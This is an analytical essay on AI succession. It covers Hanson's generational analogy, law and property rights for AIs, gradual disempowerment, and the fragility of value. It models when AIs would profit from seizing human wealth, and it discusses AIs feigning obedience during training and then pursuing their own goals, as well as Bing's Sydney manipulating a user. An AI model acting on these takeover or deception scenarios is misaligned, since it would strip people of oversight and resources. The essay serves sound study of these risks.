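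In the same post, Hanson offers a thought experiment that comes close to answering this. He imagines that the industrial revolution never happened, so the economy still doubles every thousand years, but that a tiny fraction of each generation have their brains preserved in plastic and are revived at some point during the next thousand generations. He asks whether this would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable, forcing the present generation to ensure that no later one ever had the wrong values. It seems clear that it wouldn't, because the revived people would be bewildered newcomers to a world that already ran well without them.

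But in a sudden boom, every living human would be in the position of those guests. A society can easily be kind to a few confused visitors from the past, and the visitors can safely let others run things when those others are still human. The thought experiment shows that a civilisation can survive having people from many eras in it, but not that people from the earliest era would be safe. Their safety depends on whether successive generations share power closely enough for each to protect the one before.

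The speed of change therefore affects the practical advice, even if it doesn't change the kind of conflict. People who live through two doublings in their adult lives can let the young make mistakes and correct the worst ones later, but people who live through 120 doublings would have to make most of their arrangements beforehand.

### How fast do the values of AI models change?

New AI models arrive quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, and the company had planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A developer that released a flagship model only once every three months would still release 120 in thirty years, about the time it takes one human generation to replace another.

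A more capable model doesn't necessarily have different values. OpenAI kept building more capable systems, but in its tests behaviour improved with GPT-6 Astra and then got worse with GPT-6.1. Hanson's assumption that values change roughly in step with growth may be wrong for AI models, as it was partly wrong for Asian countries.

The effect of small changes over many versions depends on whether they accumulate. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the balance between deference and caution shifted by 0.33 standard deviations. Suppose, for illustration, that every new version shifts by that much. If all the shifts went in the same direction, 120 versions would add up to about 40 standard deviations, which would make the last model unrecognisable. If each shift went in a random direction, the typical distance from the starting point would be 0.33 × √120, or about 3.6 standard deviations. If the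 developer pulled each version back towards the same target, the distance might never be much more than 0.33.

Two features of current training favour the last of these. Developers usually train each new base model on human writing again, and they can train its character towards the same written description as before. These give successive models a common reference point, somewhat as evolved human nature does for successive generations of children. That reference point weakens when a developer trains a model on an earlier model's output, or has an earlier model judge its answers, because any flaw in the earlier model can pass to the next and grow. The human writing is changing too, as more of the text people publish comes from AI.

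A company can replace an AI model overnight, even one that millions of people use, whereas human cohort replacement happens as older people die. The new model brings whatever values it happens to have. The company can also delay the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, and spend the extra weeks finding out what those values are. People therefore still have some control over the speed of succession, but a company that waits may lose customers to a competitor whose model has been examined less carefully.

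## Does the power gap break the comparison?

Hanson's retirement and bequest contracts will protect people only if AI successors want what people can offer and obey the law that enforces the contracts. Chalmers doubted both conditions because AI+ systems, which are more intelligent than any human, would be far more powerful than people. He thought it far from clear that people could offer these systems enough to outweigh what they could gain in other ways, or that the systems would have much incentive to respect human law. He called this enormous difference in power a disanalogy with the old and the young.

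Suppose a retired couple pays the strongest man in town 1,000 dollars a month to guard a house with a million dollars in the safe. If the police can stop him from emptying the safe, the arrangement may last for years. If nobody can stop him, the monthly fee does little to explain why he stays honest, and the couple has to rely on his kindness.

Chalmers reached a similar conclusion, writing that both matters depend greatly on the AI systems' values and motives. Systems with values enough like ours might want something from people and might have reason to respect a stable legal order. Even then he had doubts, citing what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. The invaders had the same evolved feelings as indigenous people and often traded and signed treaties with them, but still took much of their land. If the systems' values are unlike ours, we can infer little about what they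 will do from how people treat contracts. Hanson had offered contracts as an easier route than making sure that AI has the right values, but in Chalmers' view, contracts will work only if someone has already made sure that the values fall within an appropriate range.

That makes Hanson's remedy look circular, but the range of values compatible with it may be quite wide. A machine that wanted only paperclips could keep its contracts for decades if it needed steel from other machines and a court to make them deliver. It would have to plan ahead, but it could do that without caring about anyone. The condition about power is harder to meet, because a machine that could just take the steel wouldn't need the court.

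### Comparable neighbours

In his rejoinder, "When Is 'Soon'?", Hanson accepted that the gap could be enormous but denied that it was new. He wrote that people many generations apart have always differed enormously in power, and that later generations have had little incentive to respect the wishes of remote ancestors. He thought conflict stayed manageable mainly because adjacent generations, who were alive together, had roughly comparable power, and much less because they shared values. If adjacent generations of successors also have comparable power, he saw no reason why they couldn't manage their conflicts as our ancestors did, with the same events happening closer together.

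Hanson used his thought experiment about brains preserved in plastic to answer the objection that more generations would now overlap. A thousand generations of 25 years last 25,000 years. Over that time, an economy that doubles every thousand years would double 25 times and grow to more than 33 million times its original size. The last sleepers to wake would meet hosts far more powerful than they are. Society would stay peaceful, as he says, but the sleepers would have no way to enforce their claims.

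Hanson also accused Chalmers of assuming a sudden local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI system very quickly outgrows the rest of the world. His example was a harmless-looking machine in a basement that becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. No other system would have comparable power. Chalmers had said he was discussing great growth within centuries, and Hanson wanted him either to admit he had foom in mind or to explain why the same fears arise without it.

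The charge is only partly fair. Chalmers doesn't mention a lone machine in his reply, and there would be a gap between people and AI+ however gradually AI+ arrived. But he does treat "humans" and "AI+ systems" as two parties with nobody in between. In a gradual transition there would be many parties in between, and their interests would matter.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson said he expects gradual progress because most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total. He also estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. His prediction of gradual progress has held up better, since several rival companies have improved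 their models step by step and none has left the others far behind.

### A chain of forty links

Suppose Hanson is right about gradual progress, and a new generation of AI appears every year, each 1.2 times as powerful as the last. "Power" here means roughly what a generation could win if everyone fought over resources. Each generation would be close in power to the ones just before and after it. But a person who lives 40 more years would share the world with AIs 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, times as powerful as those at the start of that period. If human generations also grew 1.2 times as powerful each time, but came 25 years apart, the gap after 40 years would be only about 1.3 to 1.

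Hanson's condition therefore holds between each generation and the next, but a living person faces the kind of power gap that used to separate people from the long dead. She is adjacent only to the first generation of AI, so her safety depends on whether the protection that adjacent generations give each other extends to her from later ones.

The power gap might break the comparison, but if each generation is less than twice as powerful as the one before, no generation can dominate all the others by itself. Suppose people have a power of 1, each of the 40 generations after them is 1.2 times as powerful as the last, and all of them stay in existence. The total power is then about 8,814, of which the newest generation has 1,470, or one sixth, so it can't rob the rest if they stand together. In general, if each generation is g times as powerful as the last, the newest has a share of about (g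 − 1)/g in a long chain, which reaches one half only when g is 2. This is a better argument for Hanson than his appeal to precedent, because it doesn't require successors to feel anything for their elders.

However, the newest four generations together have 52 percent of the power and could rob everyone else. The oldest of the four has a good reason to refuse, because a year later it will no longer be among the newest four, and the others may rob it too. A rule that the new may not rob the old would suit almost every generation of AI.

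People couldn't do much to uphold that rule, because they have about 0.01 percent of the power. A rule that protected everyone older would keep them safe, but one that protected only older AIs would serve the AIs just as well.

Hanson's argument also depends on older AI systems continuing to run. Companies now retire old models when they release new ones, and software that no longer runs can't defend anybody's property. If only the latest models were running in forty years, there would be no systems of intermediate power between them and people, and the gap would look much as Chalmers described it. Anyone who relies on Hanson's argument should therefore want old AI systems to survive and to own something worth defending.

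### When does seizure pay?

A simple model shows what the successors would be weighing up. Let W be the world's wealth and h the share that people own, so that taking everything from them yields hW. The direct cost of taking it is c. Seizure might also damage the successors' own legal order. Let p be the chance that it does, and L what they would then lose. Finally, let V be the value to them of the work that people would otherwise have gone on doing. Successors who care only about their own wealth will honour human claims if

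pL + c + V > hW

The payments in Hanson's contracts don't appear on the left, because people who can no longer do useful work can pay only out of hW. The successors could take at once whatever these people would hand over in instalments. Compound interest doesn't change this, because a bequest of 1,000 dollars that grows to 131,500 over a century raises both what successors would gain by keeping the bargain and what they would gain by breaking it.

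If AI is so far ahead that fighting costs nothing and human work is worthless, c and V are both zero and the outcome depends only on pL. The table shows an example in which total wealth is 1,000 units and the successors would lose half of what they own if the law broke down.

| People's share of wealth | Gain from seizure | Successors' loss if the law breaks down | Seizure pays if the chance of breakdown is below |
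|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 450 | 22% |
| 1% | 10 | 495 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 499.5 | 0.2% |

Owning only a small share of the wealth protects people, because stealing it isn't worth the risk of punishment. That share might still be enough to live on. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argued that modest savings now and secure property rights in the future could ensure that many of one's descendants survive among much richer neighbours. His earlier post, *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), compares life among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad, where a retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the locals to respect her property. Hanson thought people could expect a long and prosperous future if the robots used the same law among themselves as with us.

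But a smaller human share also means people can buy less help, and the chance that a seizure would make the law break down may fall as the share shrinks. The law would break down because other owners saw the seizure and feared they would be next. They would have less reason to be afraid if the victims were few, poor and obviously different from everyone else. If people's share fell tenfold while the chance of breakdown fell a hundredfold, people would be in more danger than before.

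### Can the law leave people out?

Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* gives the best account of why the chance of breakdown might stay high. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone a stronger party tries to rob. Someone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority, and everyone he approaches has a reason to report him. If the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has just shown that majorities can get away with robbery, so many of them should expect to be among the next victims. This reasoning doesn't depend on human feelings, so it could apply to very powerful robots, provided there are enough of them and no small group of them is stronger than the rest.

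Grace saw a serious danger in any obvious line between humans and robots. If everybody can tell the two apart at a glance, each robot can guess which side the others will take without asking, so conspirators don't have to risk recruiting anyone. The line also makes it easy to believe that the robbery will stop at that line. She therefore recommended a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, and warned against separate laws for humans and robots.

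Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), uses Alaska to illustrate the fear of being the next to lose one's property. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't take Alaska's wealth is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. He concludes that AIs with property of their own would have a similar reason to leave people's property alone, even after human work had become worthless.

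Alaskans are an easy case, though, because they are fellow citizens and no clear line divides them from other Americans. Americans did take land from people who were on the other side of such a line. In the 1830s, under President Andrew Jackson, the government stripped the Cherokee of territory that its own treaties had recognised. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans too, because other tribes could no longer trust American offers and the wars with them got worse. But white settlers' titles to their own farms remained valid. In the same decades, American courts enforced contracts between free people while southern state law treated enslaved people as property. A legal order can evidently exclude millions of people and still work for those it includes.

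A case from Portugal points the other way. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of how the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants whose families had converted from Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to a merchant couldn't get it back once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Although the converts were a distinct group, robbing them damaged trade for everyone because they held other people's money. This fits Grace's advice. To be safe, people would need to be partners, creditors and shareholders throughout the successors' economy, so that nobody could cancel their claims without cancelling many others.

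Assadi names three arrangements that could replace general property rights: rights for a single superintelligence, for the agents best at coordinating, or for AIs alone. The first is Hanson's foom case, and Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. He doubts that the other two would come about if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside mixed organisations. He points out that Amazon is far better at coordinating than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, yet the man keeps his ice cream. His worst case is that a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets ours, as the British met the Tasmanians. The British killed the Tasmanians in a brief colonial war or removed them to a penal colony.

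Assadi's argument assumes that AIs will need property law. The abstract of a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, suggests that they may need law less than we do. People value rules partly because they can process only so much information, play favourites, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits would have less reason to value the rule of law. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can have trouble proving what they know or binding their future selves. AIs couldn't solve these problems by showing each other their code, because neural networks are opaque even to the AIs built on them.

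Hanson is probably right that AIs will need some kind of law, but it protects people only if the same law covers both humans and AIs. He hopes that breaking one contract would endanger all the others. This is most plausible while human and AI property are thoroughly mixed, and people would have to arrange that mixing before they become too weak to insist on it.

### Making trade worth more than war

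Under current law, an AI system couldn't sign one of Hanson's contracts, because it is its owner's property and can't own anything itself. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that AIs with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as companies can. They propose this to keep humans safe, and they don't assume that AIs are conscious.

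They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it. Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side, which for people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, even though both would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

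A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish it. Salib and Goldstein think small contracts would help. A court can enforce the exchange of one vaccine formula for some computing time. In their model, each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's total is 5,001, more than it could gain by attacking. People and AIs would then both have a selfish reason to keep trading.

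This result depends on the AI expecting to trade with people far into the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would in general only raise the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange counts for a fraction δ of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If an AI thought that each exchange had more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last worthwhile one, no number of exchanges would be enough. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little. Still, an AI that expects to outgrow its need for people soon has less reason to keep trading with them now.

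Peace is also not guaranteed, even when both sides would gain most from trade, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, peace and mutual attack. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help both sides settle on peace by showing that people mean to trade.

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to explain what people could sell to minds that are better at everything. Alice, a lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up 500 dollars in earnings. Betty needs an hour and charges 300 dollars, so Alice hires her even though Betty is slower. In the same way, an AI with the goal of discovering prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers so that it could use all its computing power for the search.

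This works only if people don't use up the resource that the AI is short of. If chips are scarce, the AI can employ people without using any. If energy is scarce, people compete for it just by staying warm and fed. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would then have a strong incentive to take all of it and "let humans starve in the dark". In the model, V would be negative, because the energy needed to keep people alive would be worth more than their work.

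They limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, a wide band around the human level. If AIs could defeat people with almost no risk or loss, rights would make no difference. Their example of a destructive war shows how people's position worsens before that point. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, and both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them more. If the AIs would instead win 99.9 percent of the time and the war would destroy only 1 percent, they can expect 98.9 percent from fighting, so a peaceful division that they would accept leaves people 1.1 percent at most. Both sides still prefer peace, but on much worse terms for people.

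That may be why Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private. They fear that a sudden gain in power would shift the payoffs and make people's promises to AIs less believable. Hanson wanted contracts so that people could live with rapid growth in their successors' abilities. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is the closest to his in recent work, but they want people to slow that growth.

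### Losing ground without a fight

Hanson challenged his critics to explain why anyone should have foom-like fears without foom. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason that requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor a plot among AIs. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because these systems can't run without people. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms need people as workers and customers, and governments need their taxes.

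If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and human oversight will lose to firms that don't. Most income then no longer goes to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Each loss makes the others harder to prevent, because companies that grew rich by replacing people can spend their money on changing laws and opinions.

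Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The chain of forty AI generations shows how the first can lead to the second even if no one breaks a contract. Savings that earn 5 percent a year grow sevenfold in 40 years. If the economy grows 20 percent a year, as AI power did in the example, it becomes 1,470 times as large, and the savings shrink to about 1/209 of their original share of it. If the price of land and energy rises as fast as the economy, the savers can buy only 1/209 as much of either, and they might be unable to heat their homes even if their retirement contracts are honored in full.

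Hanson could reply that people should own shares in the AI economy, so that their wealth grows with it. That would solve much of the problem for people with money to invest. But it would also keep humans' share of the wealth large, which makes seizing it more tempting. People with no savings would depend on governments that no longer needed them.

Retired people do little paid work and rich countries still look after them fairly well, but this seems a weak counterexample because retired people have other sources of support. Many of them vote, they have children who care about them, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to retire too. An AI can expect to become outdated, so it might support generous treatment of outdated AIs, but it can't expect to become human. Retired people also live in economies that still depend on people of working age, and no country has had to decide how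 to treat its citizens when it needs none of them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed many human workers, the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be much weaker. If progress continues, Kulveit and colleagues do answer Hanson's challenge, because they start from the same slow growth and competitive markets that he expects.

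### People as the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, reverses the roles in Hanson's comparison. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said at a conference in August 2025 (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*). Hinton wants people to give up trying to dominate AI and take the position of the baby, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*.

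Hinton thinks control by force won't work. According to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, he said AI systems will be much smarter than us, and asked his audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them. Three-year-olds could hardly make an adult do anything against her will. The columnist Palmer reports Hinton's claim that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being willingly letting a less intelligent one control it.

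Hinton's image of a mother and baby suits the size of the power gap better than Hanson's image does. A baby has no savings and can't go to court, but it is usually safe because of what its mother values, and Chalmers said everything would depend on values. Hinton's proposal therefore gives up the main attraction of Hanson's contracts, that people wouldn't have to get their successors' values right.

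Human mothers also had help from evolution, which shaped parental care over millions of years because parents who neglected their young left fewer descendants. Even so, people have killed infants in severe shortages, as Hanson noted. AI developers can't rely on evolution to make an AI caring, and training it to act lovingly might produce the behaviour without the care.

If the training did work, the AI would probably be less obedient than Hinton's claim about control suggests. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she still decides what it eats and keeps it away from the stove however loudly it objects. Parents hand these decisions over to their children as they grow up. People might never catch up with an AI mother, so while they still had a say, they would have to settle which decisions it must leave to them.

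## Does the case against AI successors also count against our human descendants?

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's values must match ours very closely, because a future run on slightly wrong values would be almost worthless. But our great-grandchildren's values won't match ours exactly either. Hanson objects that Yudkowsky's reasoning, if it were sound, would give us as much reason to fear them as to fear machines.

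### One missing value

Yudkowsky's fragility of value thesis, stated in *Value is Fragile* (2009), is that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come reliably and in detail from human morals and "metamorals". Metamorals seem to be the standards people use when they revise their morals.

To support this claim, Yudkowsky imagined minds with every human value except one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might enjoy the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery when it hadn't. He also described a mind that made real discoveries but had no experiences, so nobody was there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind was possible. He claimed that there was more than one value whose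 loss alone would make the future worthless, but not that this was true of every value.

Yudkowsky argued that a clever mind would not necessarily get bored, because an efficient searcher tries new things only until it has found something good enough, and then mostly sticks with it. A person who has eaten at every restaurant in town and knows which is best may still be glad when a new one opens. Yudkowsky thought evolution happened to give people this taste for novelty, and that most possible minds would lack it.

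He said he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value, and he saw no reason to expect one if nobody with any power shared that value.

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes an objection by Katja Grace. If we call human values fragile, she says, we could just as well call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. The minds Yudkowsky imagines each lack one entire value, and Grace doubts that training produces errors of that kind. An AI might instead have all our values but give some too much weight. How much harm that would do depends on how the values interact.

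### Splitting 100 units

Suppose a successor has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y, such as pleasure and novelty. People care about both, but the successor cares only about x, so it spends all 100 units on x.

If the true value of the result is √x + √y, each good is worth having even without the other. The successor's choice is then worth √100 + √0 = 10. The best choice, 50 units of each, is worth 2√50, or about 14.1, so the mistake loses less than a third of the possible value. If the true value is √(xy), each good is worthless without the other, so the successor's choice is worth 0, while the best choice is worth 50.

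Yudkowsky's examples rely on something like the second formula, since he thinks endless bliss without novelty is worth nothing. Carlsmith is closer to the first. He doesn't like the idea of a universe in which everyone lives in a machine that feeds them perfect experiences, but he would give up a lot to have it instead of a universe of paperclips.

The table shows what happens if some of the resources go to y after all. The percentages are shares of the best possible value.

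| Units spent on y | If value is √x + √y | If value is √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0% |
| 1 | 77% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 80% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

Even under the harsher formula, spending one unit of resources in a hundred on whatever the successor neglected preserves a fifth of the possible value, and spending ten preserves more than half. People could do this if they kept a small share of the world's resources.

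They could also come from a successor that cares about y, but less than it should. If it maximises √x + ½√y, it gives y half the proper weight and still spends 20 units on it. But suppose it values each extra unit of x as much as the last, and maximises x + 0.99y. Every unit is then worth slightly more to it when spent on x, so y gets nothing, and a 1 percent error in the weights does as much damage as leaving y out altogether.

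AI researchers call a more general version of this problem extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree about every ordinary choice but disagree sharply about extreme ones, and a powerful optimiser pursues extreme options. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but if you stay on, the red line takes you to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

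### Ice cream and sucralose

The fragility thesis describes what would follow if AI successors had slightly wrong values, but it doesn't show whether they will. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that they will. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work such critics accuse of endangering the world, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

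Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with human evolution. Our ancestors needed calories, so natural selection favoured those who liked sweet food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and gives them almost no energy. Selection also favoured those who liked sex, but people now use contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution rewarded would have had trouble predicting either. In the same way, an AI might behave obediently throughout its training and then, once it had the power, invent what they call its own "sucralose version of subservience". It could pursue most of the goals it might have more efficiently without people around.

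Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI that replaced us to enjoy itself. They think a machine could feel joy if people carefully designed it to, but that an AI with strange goals wouldn't arrange for happiness because it wouldn't care about it. Their book compares this to how we would see aliens who care that every home contains a prime number of stones. We could build such homes but don't, because we don't care about the number.

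Hanson replied that the book's arguments "prove way too much". He divided all future creatures that change through training or selection into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be much stronger than us, so by the book's reasoning they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. That argument doesn't depend on their being machines, so it applies equally to human descendants whose culture has changed. Hanson assumes that nobody wants to prevent those descendants from existing.

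Hanson attributes a stronger claim to the book than it makes. He says we can reasonably doubt that past training lets us predict "nothing at all" about what a mind will want. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed this. The weaker claim that training leaves important things unpredictable would be enough for their argument. That claim wouldn't apply equally to all descendants, since we might know much more about some than about others.

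Commenters on Vasco Grilo's January 2026 repost of Hanson's review disagreed about how predictable human tastes were. Falk Lieder argued that evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as nourishing food, so we should expect new inventions to set off those detectors without being useful. On this view, people could have foreseen inventions like sucralose and contraception. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism.

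Both seem to be right, but neither mentions that we have much more evidence about humans than about AI. Nobody could have deduced monasteries from natural selection, yet we can predict fairly well that people born in 2150 will enjoy food, company and jokes, because people in thousands of cultures have done so. We have only a few years of experience with AI, all with systems weaker than the ones in question. Hanson would answer that culture makes people very pliable, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore changes in human values because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. But even the most pliable people on record have kept the capacity for joy, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to lack.

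### How many chances?

Hanson also thinks there might be a long period in which people watch what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares write as if people could influence an AI's values only at the start. Grilo's repost includes a comparison by the philosopher Maarten Boudry that supports Hanson's view. Dog breeders didn't need to predict every detail of a dog's mind, because they let the friendly dogs reproduce and put down the ones that attacked people. Developers still choose which AI models to release in much the same way.

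Mowshowitz replies that people's influence will decline rapidly once AI is sufficiently superhuman, whereas a breeder has to be able to put the dog down. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), thinks the outcome depends on how fast that point arrives. In a sudden takeoff, people get one attempt and can't learn from their mistakes, but if AI improves continuously, they can study each system before building the next. She criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for hardly defending a sudden takeoff, although Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it.

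Collier also points out that AI systems have so far misbehaved from motives anyone can understand. In one alarming case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in its persona "Sydney", tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. She agrees that fixes that worked on such models may not work on much more capable ones, but thinks the book should have mentioned that this kind of misbehaviour has since become rare.

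### Changing the engine

The best answer to Hanson came in the comments under his review, evidently from Yudkowsky, since it repeats Yudkowsky's old arguments in his style and Hanson's response refers to "your book". Yudkowsky wrote that fun and other good things can last if minds that love fun choose to make more minds that love fun. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, he argued, but that doesn't mean any change to a car will make its engine fail. An engineer who knows what she is doing can improve the engine, while random changes to the blueprint, which he called "Engine Design Drift", will certainly make it fail.

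Hanson replied that the book doesn't discuss changes made with such knowledge. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought they would be easier to make in human descendants than in AI.

The comparison with engines seems at first to favour AI. Developers decide far more about a model than parents decide about a child, and nobody designed the change from the values of medieval farmers to those of modern Australians. If random changes damaged values the way they damage engines, human culture should have broken down long ago.

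Two things have helped protect people from disastrous changes in human values. Cultural change mostly leaves people's evolved emotions alone, and societies with disastrous customs tended to collapse or copy more successful neighbours, which kept the worst changes from spreading. AI developers, by contrast, can alter everything about a mind but don't yet understand in detail what they are altering. Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the charge that his argument rules out every kind of change, but it doesn't show that human change will always be safe. Gene editing could end the first protection, and a world with fewer competing societies could weaken the second.

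### What would the Greeks say?

In an earlier essay in the same 2024 series, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's case as an accusation of prejudice. On this reading, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and take their property, and more likely to want a world that is worthless to us. Hanson denies both. If he is right, the extra fear is just favouritism towards one's own group, which he calls "othering" the AIs.

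Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you have good reason to keep him away from your children. Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans will be stranger than we expect. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants made a world with no value to us. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to try to influence human values too, and would have no less reason to worry about AI.

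In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson reports that most people who answered him online worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they assumed that humans would still share more of our values. He says they couldn't really explain that assumption. He also asks readers how sure they are that very different human descendants wouldn't kill earlier generations. Evolved human nature is part of an explanation, but it hasn't prevented massacres, so Hanson's question is fair.

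He often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, since nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even creatures that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we hadn't interfered with their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve after learning the facts and thinking carefully.

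The ancient Greeks might have come to agree with us about slavery. If Aristotle would have accepted, after talking with us, that nobody is by nature another person's property, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't make much use of this argument, because he thinks reason has had little to do with changes in values. As Carlsmith reads him, the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, yet we should follow their example and leave our descendants' values alone. If we did, we would likely be horrified by our descendants too.

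Nobody can run the test, but Hanson and Mowshowitz argued about its likely result in a conversation that Lantz paraphrases. Hanson said the ancients would be upset that we no longer worship their gods, honour our ancestors or defer to our elders, and that we care more about romance than about family duty. Mowshowitz thought most of them would come to accept these changes. He said much of their worship was a kind of trade, and people who learned that Apollo gave them nothing in return might stop sacrificing to him without regret. Hanson answered that people didn't see their own attitudes to marriage, war and death as practical calculations.

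Mowshowitz also said he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC. If he means it, a future civilisation's values could differ from ours as much as those of past human societies did without losing most of what he cares about.

Hanson asked Grace how much of what we value has to survive for the future to count as good. He suggested that you might not mind if people forgot a certain song, so long as they still liked hip hop. You might not mind losing hip hop if they still liked music, or losing music if they had something else that was complex and took skill. According to Lantz, Hanson was bothered that there is no principle for deciding how general the standard should be. A very specific standard would rule out our own grandchildren, while a general enough one would let in some quite strange machines. But some outcomes would fail any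 of these standards. Grace said she wouldn't like a world in which all that happened was that a number in a ledger got bigger, and she could be sure of that without knowing exactly what she valued most.

Someone who accepts that human drift could be bad might still think it wrong to interfere. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who lives by moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith still admits some discomfort about being the one who decides, and he thinks Hanson is right to notice it.

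Some researchers treat the quality of a human future as a separate problem from survival. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, but its future would be only 10 percent as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best possible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80 percent of 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent. But anyone who thinks value is fragile should find a low figure plausible, even for a future run by humans.

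In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett instead uses the likeness between AIs and children in the AIs' favor. He would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would human children who don't share his exact values. He says "some" control, and giving each party a small share is much safer than giving one party total control.

### Are other people paperclippers too?

The fragility of value is a problem even among people alive today. Carlsmith notes in his second essay that several of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in an experience machine. On Yudkowsky's account, a future run on their ethics would lose nearly all its value. If they would still hold these views on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers relative to him.

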